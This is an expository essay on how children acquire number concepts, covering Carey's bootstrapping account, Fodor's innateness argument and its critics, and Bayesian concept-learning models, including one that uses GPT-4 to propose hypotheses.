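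The stages may be less sharp than the task suggests. Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, showed pairs of pictures to 143 children, aged three years and nine months on average, and asked questions such as which one had four ducks. The children's performance depended on both the size of the numbers and the ratio between them, which suggests that they used both early systems. Earlier experiments of this kind found that children who could reliably hand over only two or three objects did better than chance with larger numbers. So a child may know roughly what "eight" means before they can hand over eight things.

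### How the count list could get its meaning

Carey's explanation is Quinian bootstrapping, which she named after Quine, who had proposed that people can use part of a system of symbols before they understand it. For counting, it goes as follows:

1. The child memorises the number words in order and learns to touch one object for each. The words are placeholders, and "one, two, three, four" means no more to her than "eeny, meeny, miney, mo".
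2. Separately, she learns what the first few words mean. Mathieu Le Corre and Carey propose that she stores a model of a collection of two objects for "two" and of three for "three". She then applies "three" to any collection whose members she can pair off with those in the model. Infants can already pair things off, but the stored models and their links to words are new.
3. She notices, perhaps not consciously, that when she counts three cups she ends on "three", which is the word she would have used for them anyway.
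4. She draws an analogy between going one word further along the list and adding one object to a collection. She concludes that if a number word applies to collections of a certain size, the next word applies to collections with one more object. This gives meanings to "five", "six" and "seven".

A parrot may have made a similar inference. Irene Pepperberg had taught Alex, an African grey, to use the words "one" to "six" for collections of objects, and then to name the written numerals 1 to 6. He next learned the names of the numerals 7 and 8, and that 6 is less than 7 and 7 is less than 8. Nobody had taught him to use these names for collections of seven or eight things. But the first time Pepperberg's team asked him about seven objects, he gave the right word, and he later picked out the right collection of seven or eight blocks in 11 of 12 trials.

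Carey calls Alex's inference "wildly unwarranted", because everything he had learned was consistent with "seven" meaning twenty. The result makes it more plausible that a child could infer a word's exact meaning from its place in an order. But Carey and Pepperberg did not know how finely Alex could already distinguish numbers, so he may have been attaching words to sizes he could already represent.

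Carey agrees with Fodor that most lexical concepts have no parts, but she rejects his premises that all learning is hypothesis testing and that any new concept must be a logical construction out of old ones. She points out that memorising the count list, like memorising a telephone number, does not involve confirming a hypothesis. Children could then link the list to small collections by simple association, because the same words appear in the list and label the collections.

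The last step is harder to square with Carey's denial, because the child infers a general rule, and she herself calls this an induction. But the hypothesis is about words and adding objects, so the child can form it without the concept SEVEN, whereas Fodor's subject needed the concept GREEN to guess that flurg things are green.

### Fran and Jan

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) ask whether the rule in the last step leads to the right numbers. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can count to nine and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both infer that the next word goes with one more object. Fran then learns to count in the usual way, but Jan's "diabolic parent" teaches her to say "none" after "nine" and then start again from "one". For a plate of eleven cookies, Fran says "eleven" and Jan says "one".

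Jan follows the rule, because she moves on to the next word in her sequence whenever someone adds a cookie. But her system has only ten numbers, which repeat like the hours on a clock. So the rule cannot be enough to give a child the concept NATURAL NUMBER.

Rips and colleagues say what would have to be added:

- The list has a first word that does not come after any other.
- Two different words never have the same next word.
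- Nothing is on the list unless one can reach it from the first word by repeatedly going to the next.

These are essentially the axioms that the mathematician Richard Dedekind used to define the natural numbers in 1888. A child who had worked them out would already have the concept of natural number and would not need bootstrapping.

As *Bootstrapping of integer concepts* (Pantsar, 2021) explains, the philosopher Jacob Beck replied in 2017 that this is a problem for all learning from examples. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so on any account of how children learn numbers, they might go astray at some later point. Rips and colleagues had anticipated this reply. In their view, the twins are not choosing between two rules for continuing the list, because neither twin knows any words after "nine". The phrase "the next word" has no definite meaning for them beyond that point.

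Pantsar thinks a child could also go wrong in a less contrived way. The approximate system represents larger numbers as closer together, so a child who relied on it might take each number word to mark a smaller step than the one before. He suggests that children avoid this because they learn to count in a culture where people already treat the steps as equal. A similar point seems to apply to Jan, because in practice other people give children the rest of the list and eventually the rules for extending it.

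In 2004 Carey wrote that learning how counting works creates "a representation of the positive integers", but by 2014 she had made clear that a child who can use the first ten or so number words does not yet have a general concept of the integers. The argument from Fran and Jan is much weaker against the claim about SEVEN. The twins agree about every collection of up to nine things, and come to disagree only about whether "seven" also applies to seventeen.

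### Do children who can count know what comes next?

If children learn to count out seven objects by inferring that the next word means one more, they should then know that adding one object to five makes six. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested this in 2012 with 84 children who had passed the "give me N" task. Many did not know that neighbouring numbers in their count list differ by one, or which of two numbers was larger. They did better with small numbers such as five than with numbers like 25, even if they could count well past 30.

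In 2017 Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and Barner reported a study of 100 children aged four to seven. Children did not know that every number has a successor, a number one greater than it, until they were about five and a half or six, roughly two years after learning to count out collections correctly.

Children can also answer from memory when asked which number comes next. *Everything is Infinite*, a 2023 study of four- to seven-year-olds, therefore asked them to continue counting in an invented language by saying what came after "Mobi-five". Children who understood the rules of counting were more likely to believe that you can always add one to a number, but this understanding did not predict whether they thought numbers go on forever.

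These findings are a problem for the last step of Carey's account. Children may first learn counting as a routine, in which they say the words, move one object for each, and stop at the word the adult used, without having drawn any analogy. Carey could say that their grasp of the analogy is implicit in how they count, and that the tests require an explicit answer. But then the task that is supposed to reveal the change could not distinguish a child with an implicit grasp of the analogy from one who has only learned the routine.

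### People without a counting system

If the concept SEVEN depends on a count list, people who have never learned a count list should lack the concept. In 2004 Peter Gordon studied the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose only number words, he argued, mean "one", "two" and "many". They could match small collections of objects, but only approximately matched larger ones. Michael Frank and colleagues retested them in 2008 and concluded that even the word for "one" did not mean exactly one. The Pirahã could match large collections perfectly when they could line the objects up, but made mistakes when they had to remember them.

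The Pirahã's success at lining things up does not mean that they have the concept SEVEN, because the task requires only pairing. Their failures with memory suggest that a count list is valuable partly because it lets people keep an exact number in mind. In 2004, Pierre Pica and colleagues similarly found that the Mundurukú, who have no words for numbers beyond five, could compare and add large collections approximately but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

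The Pirahã and Mundurukú differ from the usual participants in psychology experiments in many ways besides language. Homesigners, deaf people who have had no access to a sign language and communicate with gestures of their own, provide a different comparison. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on four homesigning adults in Nicaragua who used money and lived among people who counted. The four adults matched collections of up to three accurately but often got larger ones wrong, both when choosing matching sets of objects and when repeating a number of knocks.

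The Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, allow an even closer comparison, because some adults can count much further than others. In a 2022 study, Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi asked 30 Tsimane' adults to match collections, and estimated the point at which each person switched from exact answers to approximate ones. Nobody matched exactly beyond the highest number they could count to. In 2014, Piantadosi, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Gibson found that Tsimane' children learn the number words in the same order as American children, but considerably later. Together these studies are good evidence that people need a counting system to use large exact numbers, and that living among people with numbers is not enough.

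Recent studies of deaf children suggest that early language matters too. Santos, Brownell and colleagues (2026), in *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities*, compared 45 deaf or hard-of-hearing children learning spoken English with 44 hearing children. On a version of the "give me N" task that went up to six, the deaf and hard-of-hearing children averaged 3.98 and the hearing children 5.23, though the hearing children were about four months younger. The researchers then replaced each child's age with the time since the child first had access to speech, so a 40-month-old who had worn hearing aids since 10 months counted as 30 months old. The gap in number scores was then no longer statistically significant, although the evidence that it had disappeared completely was weak. A difference in vocabulary remained.

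More surprisingly, language may affect the tracking of small collections, which Carey takes to be in place before children speak. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (Quam, Carrigan and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 children aged three to seven with a wooden elephant. An experimenter dropped two or three balls into its head, let two roll out of its trunk, and asked whether any were stuck inside. The odds of getting both trials right were 2.58 times as high for children exposed to a language from birth as for those exposed later. It made no difference whether the language was English or American Sign Language.

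The researchers had predicted no difference. Their result is tentative because each child had only two trials with small numbers, and the analysis could only partly correct for the two groups' different social backgrounds. The result also does not show that language creates the ability to track objects, since infants and animals have it. But if late exposure to language makes the ability less reliable, some deaf children may begin learning number words with a weaker basis for the second step of bootstrapping.

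### Possessing a concept and being able to use it

In *Innate and Learned*, Rey (2014) doubts that evidence of this kind could ever refute Fodor. He argues that experiments with children show which concepts are manifest, meaning available for the children to think with. But expressive power depends on which concepts children possess, and they can possess a concept that is not yet manifest. On this view, bootstrapping may make SEVEN a concept the child can use, but only because the child's mind could already express it.

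Rey's reason is that a child has to understand an analogy to learn from it, and has to choose among hypotheses that her mind can already express, since otherwise nothing would explain why she chose one of them. He uses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" roughly as green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the emeralds alone cannot explain why people conclude that all emeralds are green. Likewise, the collections a child has counted are consistent with endless rules besides the right one.

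Carey replies that Rey's notion of possession is empty. If possessing a concept means only that one could end up with it, everyone agrees that newborns possess SEVEN, QUARK and DEMOCRACY, because some people do end up with them. Rey needs the stronger claim that such concepts are already in the mind, available to be selected. Carey thinks the indigo bunting shows why the stronger claim does not follow from the weaker one. A nestling could learn to steer by any of a huge number of star patterns, but that is no reason to think its brain already contains a representation of each.

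On Goodman's puzzle, she says that every theory of learning has to explain why learners favour some conclusions over others. In her account, the structures the child compares narrow the options. The count list has a fixed order and the small collections differ by one object, so it is natural to infer a rule linking the two. This explains why the child considers that rule, but, as Fran and Jan show, it does not settle how the list continues.

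Rey proposes a compromise in which learning increases what a child can actually think but not what her system could in principle express. Carey is glad to study the growth in what children can actually think, but she rejects Rey's idea of expressive power. She thinks it can only mean what a child can construct from the concepts and ways of combining them that the child can use now. Carey is right that a mere potential to acquire SEVEN is not enough for Rey's argument. But even on her definition, a child might be able to construct SEVEN before learning to count.

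### Does the analogy already use the concept?

Fodor and Rey also objected that bootstrapping is circular. To infer that each number word means one more than the last, the child has to understand ONE MORE THAN, which seems to be the relation that generates the numbers. Beck took this objection more seriously than the one about Fran and Jan.

His answer, as Pantsar reports it, depends on the difference between following a rule and representing it. A logical system can move from "P and Q" to P without containing a sentence that describes the move. Similarly, the child's object-tracking system pairs objects with symbols without having a symbol that means PAIRED. Counting games add outside constraints, because adults playing them reliably end on "three" when there are three things. These constraints allow the child to learn "one" to "four". By the time she draws the analogy, she has four words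 whose meanings differ by one object, and she can extend the pattern without having started with a general concept of number.

In Carey's own version, the child needs only to be able to take two from three and one from two, whereas the relation between a number and its successor generates an infinite series. Carey's reply meets the charge of circularity, because a child can see an object added to a pile, and add one herself, without knowing how many objects are in it. It leaves open whether she gains any expressive power. If she can think of a collection of four and of adding an object, she can already think of the result of adding an object to a collection of four. That description picks out collections of five before she knows what "five" means, much as a girl could think of the thing Daddy uses on his face before she coined RAZOR.

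### Could a child define seven?

Logicians can define SEVEN without using any number concept. We can say that there are exactly two dogs by saying that something is a dog, something else is a dog, and every dog is one or the other. The same method works for seven, though it takes 21 clauses (7 × 6 ÷ 2) to say that no two of the dogs are the same. So if children start with SOME, ALL, SAME, AND, OR and NOT, SEVEN is already within their compositional closure, and learning to count cannot add it.

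Carey concedes that if infants turned out to have enough logic to construct arithmetic, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count increases expressive power and say only that it makes number concepts available for use. She doubts that they do. She guesses that infants' logic is mostly implicit in how their minds process information, and that explicit logical concepts may themselves require bootstrapping. Evidence that infants have trouble with ALL fits her guess, but evidence that toddlers reason by elimination suggests that NOT and OR may come early.

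Even a child who had all these concepts would be unlikely to think about seven dogs with a formula containing 21 clauses. Children also do not seem to define each number as one more than the last. Davidson and her colleagues found children who could count out five objects but did not know that neighbouring numbers differ by one. If FIVE were composed of ONE MORE THAN and FOUR, these children should have known that. This finding, which casts doubt on the analogy in Carey's last step, also supports her view that number concepts are not constructions of this kind.

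For such children, the counting routine itself may connect FIVE with collections of five. On Laurence and Margolis's account, the routine would be a sustaining mechanism, and FIVE could be a primitive that the child acquired by learning a procedure. A defender of Fodor would say that the child instead has a complex concept, something like AS MANY AS I GET WHEN I COUNT TO "FIVE". Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman showed in 2012 that a computer model could learn the meanings of "one" to "ten" entirely by combining concepts it already had, so it is at least possible to learn them without new primitives.

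## How do Bayesian models learn a concept?

The computer model that learned "one" to "ten" is a Bayesian model. Bayesian models treat learning as hypothesis testing, as Fodor did, but their learner holds degrees of belief in many hypotheses at once instead of making a single guess. These models are named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister who worked out how to revise beliefs using evidence.

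A Bayesian model of concept learning starts with some primitive concepts and a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining them into candidate concepts. Each candidate has a prior, which is how probable it is before the learner has seen any examples. It also has a likelihood, which is how probable the examples would be if that candidate were the right one. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, which is how probable the candidate is once the learner has seen the examples. For a candidate h and examples d, it says:

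P(h | d) = P(h) × P(d | h) ÷ the sum of P(h′) × P(d | h′) over every candidate h′

P(h) is the prior and P(d | h) is the likelihood. Dividing by the sum makes the posteriors add up to 100 per cent.

### Learning "flurg" in the world of eight kinds

Suppose the creature with the primitives RED, CIRCLE and SMALL is learning the word "flurg". A teacher shows it flurg things, picking each one at random from all the kinds of thing that are flurg. A formula in the creature's grammar is a primitive, NOT followed by a formula, or two formulas joined by AND or OR. This gives infinitely many candidate meanings, but three are enough to show the method: RED, RED AND CIRCLE, and RED OR CIRCLE.

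If a program builds formulas by making random choices, each extra choice makes the formula less probable, so longer formulas have lower priors. A simple version halves the prior for each symbol. RED has one symbol and gets 1/2, while the other two candidates have three symbols and get 1/8 each. Rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, the priors are about 67, 17 and 17 per cent.

The teacher then shows the creature a small red circle. Four of the eight kinds are red, so if "flurg" means red, the chance that the teacher would pick this kind is 1/4. Only two kinds are red circles, so for RED AND CIRCLE the chance is 1/2. Six kinds are red or circles, so for RED OR CIRCLE it is 1/6. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.167, 0.083 and 0.028, and dividing by their sum gives posteriors of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the teacher goes on to show more red circles, the creature multiplies by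 the same likelihoods again each time:

| Candidate | Kinds covered | Prior | After one red circle | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 4 | 67% | 60% | 47% | 33% |
| RED AND CIRCLE | 2 | 17% | 30% | 47% | 65% |
| RED OR CIRCLE | 6 | 17% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

All three candidates, including RED, fit every example. But if flurg things were simply the red ones, half of them would be triangles, and the chance of seeing three circles in a row would be one in eight. The examples therefore favour narrower candidates, a preference psychologists call the size principle. It explains how someone can learn a word without hearing what the word does not apply to, as children usually must. If the fourth example is a red triangle, the probability of RED AND CIRCLE drops to zero and that of RED rises to 95 per cent.

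To decide whether a new object is flurg, the creature can add up the posteriors of all the candidates that cover it, without settling on one. The probability that red triangles are flurg is 70 per cent after one red circle and 35 per cent after three. Tenenbaum argued in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that this explains why people sometimes seem to sort things by a rule and sometimes by their similarity to earlier examples. When many candidates are still plausible, objects that resemble the examples fall under more of them, so judgments vary gradually with similarity. When one candidate dominates, people's judgments look like the application of a rule.

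No program can score infinitely many formulas, so programs usually start from one formula, change part of it at random, and tend to keep changes that raise the score. Rule and Piantadosi point out that such a learner never has to represent the whole hypothesis space at once.

### Why some concepts are harder to learn

If people have a prior like the creature's, concepts that need longer formulas should be harder to learn. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported this pattern for a wide variety of concepts made from two-valued features. He measured a concept's complexity by counting how many times features appear in its shortest formula, and found that this count was a good predictor of how hard people found the concept. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the measure with "red or square", which has a count of two. "Red or square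 but not both" has a count of four: (RED AND (NOT SQUARE)) OR ((NOT RED) AND SQUARE).

Roger Shepard and his colleagues had found a similar pattern in 1961, using eight objects with three two-valued features, like those in the creature's world. They tested six concepts, each covering four of the eight objects. People made the fewest errors on the concept equivalent to "red", and more on the one equivalent to "red circles and blue triangles". Three other concepts were harder still, with no reliable difference between them. The hardest was equivalent to grouping large red circles, small red triangles, small blue circles and large blue triangles, where knowing any two features of an object gives no clue to whether it belongs.

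Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, reproduced this order with a model called Rational Rules. For the six concepts, from easiest to hardest for people, its error rates were 0, 17, 24, 24, 25 and 48 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Two of the middle three concepts have no short formula that fits perfectly, but the model could use short formulas that are right about most of the objects. No short formula helps with the hardest concept.

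### Rational Rules

The grammar in Rational Rules produces definitions made up of alternative lists of required features, and an object falls under the concept if it has every feature on at least one list. The prior favours short definitions and definitions that use the same feature more than once. For instance, a definition with two lists of two features each is nearly three times as probable under the prior if the lists share a feature. This makes the model rely on a few informative features, as people tend to.

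Unlike the creature's likelihood, the model's does not assume that examples come only from inside the concept, because people in these experiments see labelled examples of what does and does not belong. It allows that any example might be a fluke. Each example that a definition gets wrong multiplies the definition's score by e⁻ᵇ, where b is a number the researchers set. A mistake cuts the score to about 37 per cent of what it was if b is 1, and to about 0.25 per cent if b is 6. A low b therefore favours simple definitions with a few exceptions, and a high b favours complicated definitions that fit every example. Raising b has the same effect as showing the examples more often, so the researchers raised it to imitate practice.

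Goodman and colleagues tested the model on a standard experiment in which people learn to sort nine objects with four features into two categories, A and B. No single feature sorts all nine correctly, but one feature sorts seven correctly. With b set to 1, the model mostly used one-feature rules, and its predictions explained 98 per cent of the variation in how often people put each of 16 objects in category A.

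One of those 16 objects was the prototype of category A, which differs from most members in only one feature. People put it in category A 82 per cent of the time although they had never seen it in training, and the model did so 95 per cent of the time. Every candidate concept in Rational Rules is a strict definition, and the model usually puts the prototype in category A because nearly all the best candidates include it. Psychologists have often taken results like these as evidence that concepts are prototypes. But graded judgments do not show that a concept lacks a definition, because people may only be unsure which definition is right.

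The close fit is weaker evidence that people use rules, because a rival model that compares new objects with remembered examples explained 96 per cent of the variation, though it had at least four adjustable numbers where Rational Rules had one. In *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also review explanations of why some concepts are harder to learn that do not depend on the length of a description, such as how similar a concept's instances remain when their features vary.

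Because most such experiments use a few hand-picked categories, Goodman and colleagues also ran one with randomly chosen examples. They showed 47 students drawings of amoeba-like creatures with seven two-valued features, such as a solid or fuzzy boundary and one or two nuclei. For each invented species, a student saw three to six members and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, and then judged all 128 possible creatures. The model predicted the full set of answers better than chance in 85 per cent of the 140 sessions. When the researchers adjusted it to each session, its probabilities also matched the proportion of yes answers. For example, students said yes to about half of the creatures that the model gave an even chance of belonging.

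Students mostly seemed to use rules with one or two features. One student's answers agreed 97 per cent of the time with a one-feature rule that fitted the training examples no better than some other rules did. This supports the researchers' suggestion that each person considers only one or a few hypotheses, and that the full spread of probabilities appears only across a group. If so, individuals may learn much as Fodor supposed, by trying out a guess.

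### Working out which concepts are primitive

A creature with the primitive RED and one with the primitive BLUE can think the same things, but a preference for short formulas makes them learn the same concept at different speeds. The first needs one symbol for "red" and two for "blue", and the second needs the reverse, so each finds a different concept easier to learn.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman used this in their 2016 study of how people learned which objects were "wudsy". If people had a primitive concept of "one or the other but not both", "red or square but not both" would be as short in their language of thought as "red or square", and should be as easy to learn. If people find it harder, that is evidence against such a primitive. They applied this reasoning to more than 100 concepts. Some depended only on an object's own features, as in "red or green", while others depended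 on the other objects in the set, as in "has the same shape as another object here".

Piantadosi and colleagues built versions of a Bayesian learner with different sets of logical primitives and gave each version the examples that people had seen. They compared how well the versions predicted people's answers as learning went on, allowing for people forgetting earlier examples. All the logical operators in the learner's language could in principle be built from a single primitive, NAND, which means "not both". But a mind that had only NAND would need long formulas for AND and OR, and would find many everyday combinations hard. Versions with a richer set of operators predicted people's answers better than versions with a minimal set.

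The study also found that people's learning fitted a language with general statements about objects, using concepts like SOME and ALL, but not one with general statements about features. "Every object here is red" is a general statement about objects, while "there is some feature that all these objects share" is one about features. Kemp had reached a similar conclusion in *Quantification and the language of thought*, from a different experiment in which people used general statements about objects more readily than ones about features.

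These results are evidence about which concepts adults use as building blocks. As Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge, those may include concepts that people built earlier in life and now treat as units. Even if OR is basic for adults, infants may lack it or may build it from something else. The method can also compare only the sets of primitives that researchers think to try. But it does let researchers use experiments to investigate which concepts are primitive.

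### A model that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, applied the same approach to number words. Their model hears number words together with collections of objects, and has to find a procedure that gives the right word for any collection. It starts with 15 primitives:

- three tests, for whether a collection has exactly one, two or three members
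- four operations on collections, such as picking out one member or removing some members
- the logical operators AND, OR, NOT and IF
- three operations on the memorised count list, such as finding the next word
- recursion, which lets a procedure use itself as one of its own steps

A child who knows only "one" and "two" corresponds to a procedure that says "one" for one object and "two" for two, and otherwise gives no answer. A child who can count corresponds to a recursive procedure:

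1. If there is one object, answer "one".
2. Otherwise, take one object away, apply this whole procedure to the rest, and answer with the next word on the list.

Given three cups, the procedure takes one away, then another, and assigns the word "one" to the cup that remains. It then assigns the next word, "two", to a pair of cups, and "three" to all of them. It works for any collection, as long as the list of number words is long enough.

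The researchers gave the model number words in proportion to how often they occur in speech around children aged 20 to 40 months, where "one" is by far the most common. They assumed the words were usually right but sometimes mistaken. With their main settings, a procedure scores 0.775 on an example if it gives the right word, 0.1 if it gives no answer, and 0.025 if it gives a wrong word. A procedure that leaves "five" without a meaning therefore scores better than one that guesses wrongly.

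The model went through much the same stages as children. With little data, the best procedures handled only "one", then "one" and "two", then "one" to "three". With more data, it switched to the recursive procedure and could suddenly name all ten sizes. After 200 examples, a procedure that handled only "one" to "three" ranked 1,423rd. The early procedures do well because they are simple and cover the most frequent words. But they don't predict the words for larger numbers, and eventually there are enough examples of these to outweigh the extra complexity of the recursive procedure. The change is sudden because a single procedure covers all the sizes.

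The stages also depend on a penalty for recursion, which demands more memory than other operations because a mind has to keep track of where it is in each repetition. The researchers made recursive procedures about 70 billion times less probable before the model saw any data. Without the penalty, the model began to count soon after it learned "one", because the recursive procedure is not much longer than the one for "one" and "two". With a much larger penalty, it stayed at "four" for a long time. The stages looked roughly right over a huge range of penalties, so the result does not need precise tuning. But the model cannot explain why children start counting when they do, since the researchers chose the size of the penalty.

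In the model, learners must hear enough larger number words before they can learn to count, so a child who only ever heard about one, two or three things would never learn. On Carey's account, children notice an analogy between the count list and small collections, and an analogy with small numbers might be enough. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest testing this by giving children who know "three" extra examples of larger numbers, which should help if their model is right.

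The model also fits the finding that many children who can count out five objects do not know that adding one makes six. The recursive procedure uses the link between adding an object and moving one word along the list, but does not represent it explicitly, so learners would have to examine their own procedure to discover it. The model fits children's counting behaviour less well, because children count upwards as they touch each object, while the procedure takes objects away until one is left. The researchers suggest that saying the words aloud and pointing might help children keep track of such a procedure.

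### How much is built in?

In *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013) accept that the model learns how number words relate to the sizes of collections, and that it reorganises itself in roughly the way children do. But they deny that it bootstraps in Carey's sense, and object that much of the result is built in. The model starts with tests for one, two and three objects, an operation that finds the next number word, and a way for procedures to call themselves. The counting procedure it learns is a short combination of these.

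Piantadosi and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this charge in 2012. Rips and colleagues had made it in the paper about Fran and Jan, and Piantadosi and colleagues replied that none of their model's primitives turns a representation of one number into a representation of the next. An outsider could match formulas such as "the word after the word after this one" with the numbers, but the model does not use those formulas as numbers.

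They also showed that the same model learns other systems from other data. When single objects went with "one" and all larger collections with "two", it learned a distinction like that between singular and plural. When collections of six went with "one" again, it learned a count that repeats after five, although the researchers had to adjust the search to help it find this. On ordinary data it did not learn repeating counts, because they are more complicated and predict the wrong words for larger collections. This result also depends on the choice of primitives. The researchers left out a primitive for remainders after division because they saw no reason to think young children can compute them, and they accept that adding one would change the predictions.

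These replies answer the objection that the model starts with the natural numbers, but they do not show that it bootstraps in Carey's sense. Carey thinks children gain concepts that they previously had no means of expressing, whereas the model could express the counting procedure from the start. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge this when they attribute the novelty to combining old pieces in new ways. It remains open whether that is enough to count as gaining a concept.

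The model doesn't deal with Jan's mistake either. It takes the order of the count list as given, so with Jan's repeating list it would count as Jan does. The researchers concede this but suggest that a learner could apply similar statistical reasoning to the list itself. If each of the first fifty steps along the list has led to a new word, it would be surprising if the next one did not.

### Letting a language model suggest the hypotheses

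In all these models, researchers chose the primitives by hand for one kind of task, and the models often examine far more candidates than a person could. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, address both problems by using a large language model, GPT-4, to suggest the candidates. Each candidate is a description in English paired with a short computer program that implements it. The prior favours short descriptions, and the likelihood comes from running the program to see whether it fits the examples. As new examples arrive, GPT-4 revises a small pool of candidates, and Bayesian updating determines which to keep.

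They tested this on 250 tasks in which people worked out a rule for transforming lists from a series of examples. An earlier Bayesian program with a specially designed language had searched up to 500,000 candidate rules for each new example. The new model considered only five new candidates at a time, but it was much better at predicting which rules people would find hard. This suggests that people might need few hypotheses if they have a good way of thinking of them.

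Keeping a small pool of candidates also explains why the order of examples affects what people learn. The creature's method cannot explain this, because multiplying likelihoods gives the same answer in any order. In one experiment, people who saw the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tended to conclude that the hidden category was numbers around 30. They stuck to this even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which suggest multiples of three. People who saw the same numbers with 31 near the end settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. The model showed the same effects. With its pool reduced from 70 candidates to 20, it also matched people who had to remember other numbers during the task, who stuck more firmly to their first idea.

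The model could also choose its own evidence. In a game called Zendo, players build arrangements of coloured shapes and learn whether each one obeys a secret rule. GPT-4 suggested arrangements, and the model built the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the rule most. It predicted people's later judgments better than a Bayesian model designed for the game, but too much computing power made its judgments less like people's.

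Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept that their method cannot learn anything the language model does not already understand. GPT-4 learned from human writing, which already contains descriptions such as "multiples of three". Their method may therefore show how people who already have many concepts quickly find the right combination, but it does not explain how children, who have read none of this writing, come to have those concepts.

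## Does Bayesian learning create concepts or only choose among them?

Every Bayesian learner, including the one that relies on GPT-4, is limited to the hypotheses available to it. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero, however well it fits the examples. RED AND CIRCLE could rise from 17 to 65 per cent only because it started above zero. The creature has no formula for sweet things, so it assigns no prior to the hypothesis that "flurg" means sweet.

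The support of a distribution is the set of hypotheses with a probability above zero. Rule and Piantadosi point out that statistical inference, by definition, changes the probabilities of the hypotheses in the support but not which hypotheses are in it. A Bayesian model therefore looks like a precise version of what Fodor called belief fixation. Some of the modellers have said much the same. Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum wrote in 2012 that in one sense learning is "merely the changing of one's degree of belief in a theory" (quoted in Deigan 2021, *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*).

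Goodman and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that the standard Bayesian approach does not explain where the hypothesis space comes from. Their Rational Rules model generates the space with a grammar, but the modeler still has to supply the features and operators.

### Latent and explicit hypotheses

In a tutorial on Bayesian models, Perfors and colleagues (2010) reply that there are two ways for a hypothesis to be built into a learner. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, develops the idea. The latent hypothesis space contains everything that a learner's primitives and rules could produce. The explicit hypothesis space contains only the hypotheses the learner has produced, which it can test, compare and reason with. Perfors, like Pinker, compares the learner to an English typewriter. *The Tempest* is in the typewriter's latent space from the start, but nobody can read or edit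 a copy until someone has typed one.

Perfors concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial". All concepts are innate if a concept is anything the brain could represent, but if a concept is something the mind can work with, learners gain concepts whenever they build new hypotheses. This goes further than Fodor's 1981 proposal, in which GREEN OR SQUARE was kept apart from the rest of the subject's thinking until the evidence confirmed it. On Perfors's account, GREEN OR SQUARE need not be in the mind until the learner builds it, just as the rules of chess do not list every possible game.

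Perfors argues that nobody could explain how a learner adds hypotheses to its latent space. If scientists discovered a process that did this, everything the process could ever add would form a larger latent space, which would be just as fixed from the start. The only exception would be hypotheses that appeared at random, by no process anyone could describe. She concludes that no theory could meet Fodor's standard for learning.

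This argument works for the space of everything a brain could ever come to represent. Fodor's 1975 claim was about a smaller space, which contains only what a learner can express by combining its current concepts. The argument does not show that this smaller space is fixed. A child who acquires ZEBRA in the way Laurence and Margolis describe always had the capacity for it, but no combination of her earlier concepts expressed it. In most Bayesian models the two spaces are the same, because the modeller supplies all the primitives at the start.

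Perfors also suggests that the mind may build its hypotheses out of nonconceptual material, as someone builds documents out of letters. That would explain why people cannot define DOG even if it has parts. But the success of models such as Rational Rules does not support this suggestion, because their building blocks are ordinary concepts such as RED and NOT.

### Thinking of something by luck

Deigan accepts that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses that contain those concepts, but he denies that a learner must already have a concept to consider such a hypothesis. Fodor held in 2008 that being able to think about something as C is enough for having C. To show that learning C this way is circular, he also has to assume that anyone who does think about something as C was able to. Deigan points out that people sometimes do by luck what they are not able to do. Someone who draws a ball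 at random from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls may draw number 58 without having had the ability to draw it.

Many Bayesian programs find their hypotheses by chance. Deigan's example is a model by Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum of how children learn about magnets. Suppose a child divides things into magnets, which attract one another, and other things, which magnets do not affect. She then notices that paper clips stick to magnets but not to one another. The program randomly changes parts of the current theory, and its grammar allows new categories. One change adds a third category, for things that magnets attract but that do not attract one another. The new theory fits the observations better, so the program keeps it and makes later changes to it.

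On Deigan's view, the child first thinks of something as magnetic by a fluke, before she has the concept MAGNETIC. She has the concept once the evidence has led her to keep the new theory, because she can then think about magnetic things whenever she needs to. She has also learned it, because the evidence determined whether she kept the theory. Deigan considers the objection that testing a theory is systematic, not a matter of luck. He replies by comparing the child to a bad golfer whose wild shot happens to land a foot from the hole. The golfer can make the short putt that remains, but is still not able to play the hole that well.

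Rule and Piantadosi object that this reply works only for learners that rely on chance. A learner might instead try formulas in a fixed order, shortest first, and so always arrive at the same formula from the same examples. Since luck plays no part, by Deigan's standard the learner was able to think of the formula all along, and Fodor's circularity objection applies again.

A learner's chance of finding a hypothesis may not settle whether they already had the concept, because that chance depends on how long they search. Suppose a hypothesis has one chance in 10,000 of turning up on each draw. A learner who draws 1,000 hypotheses has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, but one who draws 100,000 is almost certain to. It would be odd if the second learner had the concept from the start and the first did not, just because the second searched longer.

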